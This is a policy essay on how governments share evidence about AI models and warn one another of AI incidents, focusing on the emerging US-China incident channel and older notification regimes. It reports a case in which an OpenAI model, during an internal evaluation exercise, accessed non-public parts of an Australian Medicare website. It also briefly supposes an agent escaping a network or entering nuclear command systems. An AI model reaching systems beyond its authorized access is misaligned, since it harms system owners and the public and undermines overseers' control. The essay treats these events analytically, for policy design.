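Officials in the same government can find it hard to share evidence about an AI model. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act puts nuclear weapon design information in a category called Restricted Data, separate from ordinary classified information, and the Energy Department issues its own clearances for it. An intelligence officer with a top secret clearance therefore has no automatic right to read a nuclear laboratory's test results, and a virologist from the health department is even less likely to have access.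 If a model under test works out a correct weapon design detail, its answer may itself be Restricted Data, and the testers would have to handle the computer that holds it under the same rules.

Intelligence agencies classify information partly to protect their sources. The agency that supplied a report can forbid others to pass it on without permission, and information marked NOFORN cannot be shared with any foreigners, including allies. Combining reports can restrict access further, because US rules allow officials to classify a compilation even when every item in it is unclassified. Fewer people might then be allowed to read a joint assessment than any of the reports it draws on.

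Health records are difficult to share for other reasons. US privacy law lets hospitals report cases to public health authorities without patients' consent, but intelligence officers are not public health authorities, so this permission does not cover them. State and local governments collect most of the data and send it to the national disease agency largely by agreement. Removing names may not protect patients, since in a small county neighbours could identify five people with an unusual infection from their ages and admission dates.

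AI companies also give governments information in confidence. A US official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. A cautious official at CAISI, the US AI testing centre, may therefore decline to send a developer's results to the health department, even if the developer would have agreed. The simplest remedy is for the testing agreement to name the biological, cyber and nuclear agencies that may see the results.

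### Joint clearances, summaries and shared test sites

Since 2003, Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre has brought together staff from the intelligence agencies, police and government departments, who read the same secret reports and set a national threat level. The public sees the level and a short explanation. A similar group for AI could be small, perhaps four specialists each in biological, cyber and nuclear risk, all with every necessary clearance. Members often could not tell their home agencies the reasons for a judgement, so each agency would also need a senior official with the same clearances who could act on it.

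Agencies can share a sanitised summary with more people than the full report. American intelligence agencies write some reports with a "tearline", and the text below it gives the main finding at a lower level of secrecy, without the source or method. For a model test, this text could include the ability found, the level of confidence, the date and the recommended action. The National Nuclear Security Administration did something similar when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company's staff were allowed to read.

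A summary can also hide that two agencies are relying on the same test. Each summary should therefore include a reference number for the underlying test. The number would reveal nothing secret, but readers could tell when two reports were based on the same test.

At a shared secure test site, agencies can test a model with secret questions and take away only the results. There is a precedent in arms control, where the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked between 1996 and 2002 on instruments to check plutonium from weapons without revealing the weapons' design. A barrier built into the equipment hid the measurements, and inspectors saw only a red or green light. An AI test could have an equally limited output, such as whether the model passed a fixed number of secret questions. The Energy Department's laboratories would be the obvious American hosts,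 since they already have the buildings and staff with security clearances.

These remedies suit different kinds of evidence. Summaries are best for urgent warnings, because clearing new staff can take months. Shared sites suit planned tests. The joint group is most useful for questions that cross domains, such as whether a model that escaped from one network could get into a pathogen laboratory or a weapons contractor.

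### The network of AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the main group for cooperation between government testers, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits its work, since members have mostly compared test methods.

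In the network's first joint exercise, testers from several countries tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on general knowledge, on answering only from a supplied text, and on several languages. The second exercise, with results published in June 2025, covered ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. This finding is useful for biological and nuclear monitoring because an attacker can choose the language in which a model is least likely to refuse.

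The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of private information, and another covered hacking problems. The testers focused more on how settings, such as the number of attempts allowed, affected the results than on ranking the models. If two institutes publish different scores for the same model, this work helps officials find out whether the difference came from the model or from the tests.

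These exercises concern the least sensitive rows of the table. All members could download the models, so no company had to trust ten governments with an unreleased model. None of the three exercises tested whether the models could help with biological or nuclear weapons. The network gives its members no right to see one another's unpublished findings, so a small country can learn how to test models from it but cannot rely on it for a warning about a particular release.

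Britain and the United States have gone further. Their institutes agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together and exchange staff, and later that year both tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biology and cyber before release. In 2026 they jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but only on cyber. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute, which showed how quickly the arrangement could narrow.

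Older agreements between the United States and the United Kingdom may outlast newer ones. The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 lets them exchange nuclear weapon design information, and in 2024 they removed its expiry date. Their agreement on signals intelligence dates from 1946 and has grown to include Australia, Canada and New Zealand. They could probably share classified findings about AI and nuclear weapons under the first agreement and cyber findings under the second. No equally close arrangement covers biology, so a worrying result from a virology test could take longer to reach an ally than news of a software flaw.

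### The Australian Medicare case

Even close allies can share a warning only after someone has written it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

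The model was in an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients or clients. The harm therefore seems to have been small, but Australian officials could not check this for themselves for almost three months.

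Most of the delay may have come before OpenAI's discovery. Depending on which day in August that was, 44 to 74 days passed before it and 10 to 40 days after it. A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery would have brought the notice forward by 9 to 39 days. Only better monitoring of the agents could have removed the rest of the delay.

Neither EconoTimes nor the broadcaster VOA reports which office received the notice, or whether OpenAI sent it directly to the Australian government or through the US government. The route affects how fast anyone could act. A message to a general government address might not be acted on for days, while Australia's cyber security centre could start to preserve logs and look for other intrusions within hours.

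A developer in the same position should immediately notify the owner of the affected system and the national cyber agency, and send its own government a copy of the notice. That government can then warn other countries whose systems the same agents may have reached. Notifying Australia's AI institute would also be sensible because its staff could interpret the agent's logs, although the network has no public rule on forwarding such a notice.

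### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In the Australian case, an ally learned of the intrusion from the company responsible. If Chinese defenders had found an American AI agent in a power company's network, they might have had weeks to form their own theory before OpenAI noticed anything. The researcher Christopher LaRoche raises this possibility in an article quoted by The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, and writes that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

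After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that it would hold a dialogue on AI with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted at the time that Washington had issued no similar statement. Brookings (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of a protocol to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors.

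The first session took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced further talks and a communication channel for incidents. They published separate statements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents side by side.

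| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Subject of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |

The dates hardly differ. The difference in names matters slightly more, because the White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", while the Chinese text kept "AI". The US government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two statements probably cover the same technology. But *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two sides would therefore have no common text to consult if they disagreed about what they had promised.

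Neither statement defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA he thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to a website or other internet resource in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA he expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare intrusion would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

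Staffing for the dialogue is also unsettled. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session, so economic officials are in charge for now. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department has formal responsibility for AI. In Washington, the work is spread across the White House, State Department, Pentagon and other agencies. Someone responding to an alert would need to know which of these offices could establish whether an agent's action was authorized.

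Triolo thinks each government first needs a domestic system that requires its main AI companies to report serious incidents. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report the more serious cyber incidents within an hour, though an AI developer might not realize that its agent had caused one. American developers report control incidents to the federal government voluntarily, so an official in Washington could receive a question from China about an intrusion before any US company had admitted responsibility.

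### Whether the November talks took place

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described a channel for rapid warnings of serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also expected the United States and China to discuss how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command. A week later the governments had still published no threshold, staffing plan or procedure for responding to an alert.

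Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, but what it would cover and how it would work remained unclear. This is weaker than the September promise to "establish" a channel, although "explore" is the newspaper's word and may not reflect a change in policy.

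Bessent then went further, saying on television that the presidents had agreed at the meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account says only that the countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, and mentions no limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance. Analysts should record the agreement on military decisions as Bessent's description until China confirms it.

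The officials' dialogue was a separate event. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. By 4 December no public report had confirmed that it took place. The officials may have met quietly or postponed the talks, so the session cannot be counted as held or cancelled.

### What the Brookings and Tsinghua experts propose

Experts convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have discussed AI and national security since 2019. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, in The Straits Times, describes proposals that two participants published before the September summit. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to authorize an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important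 infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and health care, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

Jiang asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because two governments could use the phrase for different practices. One might require an officer to approve every attack, while the other might let an officer approve a whole campaign and have software choose the targets. Participants in an unofficial China-US dialogue in Dubai took up a related problem in November 2025. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that they worked through scenarios to clarify what each side meant by "loss of control" and discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers.

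Neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson's and Jiang's proposals. The ban on autonomous attacks would also be hard to verify, since the victim of a cyberattack cannot see whether a person ordered it. A shared definition and a staffed hotline seem more achievable, because officials could practise using both and neither side would have to reveal its weapons.

A hotline message is useful only if the recipient has some reason to believe it. Suppose Beijing thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and Washington calls to say it was an accident. If an honest government would send this message 90% of the time and an attacker would send it 60% of the time, the probability of an accident rises from 50% to 60%. Now suppose Washington reports the intrusion before Beijing notices it and supplies the network addresses the AI agent used. If this would happen in 50% of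 accidents but only 5% of attacks, the probability rises from 50% to about 91%. Early detection by the developer therefore lets Washington warn Beijing sooner and more credibly.

### Whether Cold War measures fit AI

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the dialogue and the channel are best judged as confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. She does not regard the US-China arrangements as arms control because they include no enforcement or verification and would leave both countries free to develop AI.

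Cold War agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union offer several models for sharing warnings. The two countries set up a direct line in 1963, after their messages had travelled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The 1971 agreement also covers signs of interference with missile warning systems or their communications. That clause would apply to an AI agent that had entered a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, and the parties would not have to define AI. China is not a party to the agreement, but the United States and China could use the same wording in one of their own.

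Other features of AI fit the old models poorly. Private companies run most advanced AI agents and may take weeks to discover what an agent has done, whereas governments owned the missiles and knew roughly where they were. A missile also has a visible launch site, but an intrusion can pass through computers in several countries, and investigators may never agree on its origin. Jiang warns that automated defences on both sides could respond to each other before officials had time to speak.

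The record of existing US-China channels is another reason for caution. Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the crisis over a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials will not talk to their US counterparts until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. In August 2022, China also suspended maritime safety talks held under a 1998 agreement, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. The talks, which are meant to prevent accidents, did not resume until 20 months later, in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

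However, military contacts between China and the US have resumed. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Both groups already deal with misunderstandings and could practise an AI scenario without a new treaty. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. If he is right, adding AI to existing exercises is more realistic than creating an ambitious new institution.

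The strongest argument for a US-China channel is that such channels cost little and can carry warnings even between governments that distrust each other. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use their round-the-clock nuclear risk reduction centres for messages about cyber incidents too. In October 2016, the United States used this link to warn Russia about interference in the American election. The message reached people who knew what to do with it, though it did not settle the dispute. A US-China channel should at least reach such people, and a monthly test message would show whether anyone answers.

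### Three existing notification systems

Governments already have systems for warning one another about outbreaks, nuclear accidents and cyber incidents.

| | International Health Regulations | 1986 nuclear accident convention | UN directory of cyber contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An event that may be a health emergency of international concern | A radioactive release, actual or likely, that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | None fixed; a state decides whether to contact another |
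| Deadline | 24 hours after the national assessment | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | None |
| Recipient | World Health Organization (WHO) | The IAEA and states that may be affected | The other state's diplomatic or technical contact |
| Binding | Yes | Yes | No |

The health regulations have the most carefully designed trigger for reporting. Officials assess whether an event has a serious effect on public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread internationally, and could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If any two of these four conditions are met, the state must report the event. States must also report even a single case of a few diseases, including smallpox. They should finish the assessment within 48 hours of learning of the event.

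This design has not guaranteed speed. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. WHO asked for confirmation the next day, and the Chinese government provided information on 3 January. The system worked partly because WHO could act on public information without waiting for a formal report. WHO declared eight international emergencies between 2009 and 2024. Seven involved diseases of natural origin, and the origin of the other, COVID-19, is disputed.

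Countries wrote the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within months of the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, which the Soviet government had announced only after a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later. The convention covers accidents at reactors and other listed facilities, but reporting nuclear weapon accidents is voluntary. The duty to report also depends on a government's own view of the danger to its neighbours. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no state told the IAEA that it was the source. Later research pointed to the southern Urals, though Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so the country of origin could have argued that it had no duty to report.

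The UN cyber directory opened in May 2024, and well over 100 states have named contacts. The UN regularly sends test messages to check that the contacts respond. This is more than the US-China channel has publicly achieved, but the directory does not oblige states to contact each other. Because the exchanges are private, outsiders have little evidence of how often states use it outside these tests.

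These systems would cover only some AI alerts. The health regulations count an occurrence that creates a potential for disease as an event, so a government should report a dangerous pathogen that someone made with a model's help. A test showing that a new model helps novices in the laboratory would probably not count, because no such occurrence has taken place. The nuclear convention would apply if an AI agent caused a radioactive release from a reactor, but not if it corrupted a missile warning. The UN directory is the best match for the Medicare intrusion, but it connects governments, so OpenAI could not have used it and the US government would have had to pass on the notice.

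The AI channel lacks a rule for when governments must give notice, and the four health questions could be adapted to provide one. Officials would ask whether an AI incident had reached systems in another country, whether it could kill people or cause serious damage, whether another government could mistake it for a deliberate attack, and whether the same model could cause a similar incident elsewhere. If they answered yes to any two, they would have to give notice within 24 hours. Any incident involving nuclear command would require notice automatically, as smallpox does under the health rules.

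The Medicare intrusion would qualify under this rule because the agent had entered a foreign system and could have done so again until OpenAI corrected the fault. A new jailbreak that reliably helped users with a dangerous pathogen would also qualify, even if no one had yet tried to make the pathogen. An agent that sent a harmless form to its own country's government probably would not. Before adopting the rule, officials could test it on past incidents to see whether it produced a handful of alerts a year or several a day. If there were too many, they could raise the damage threshold so that the staff receiving the alerts didn't learn to ignore them.
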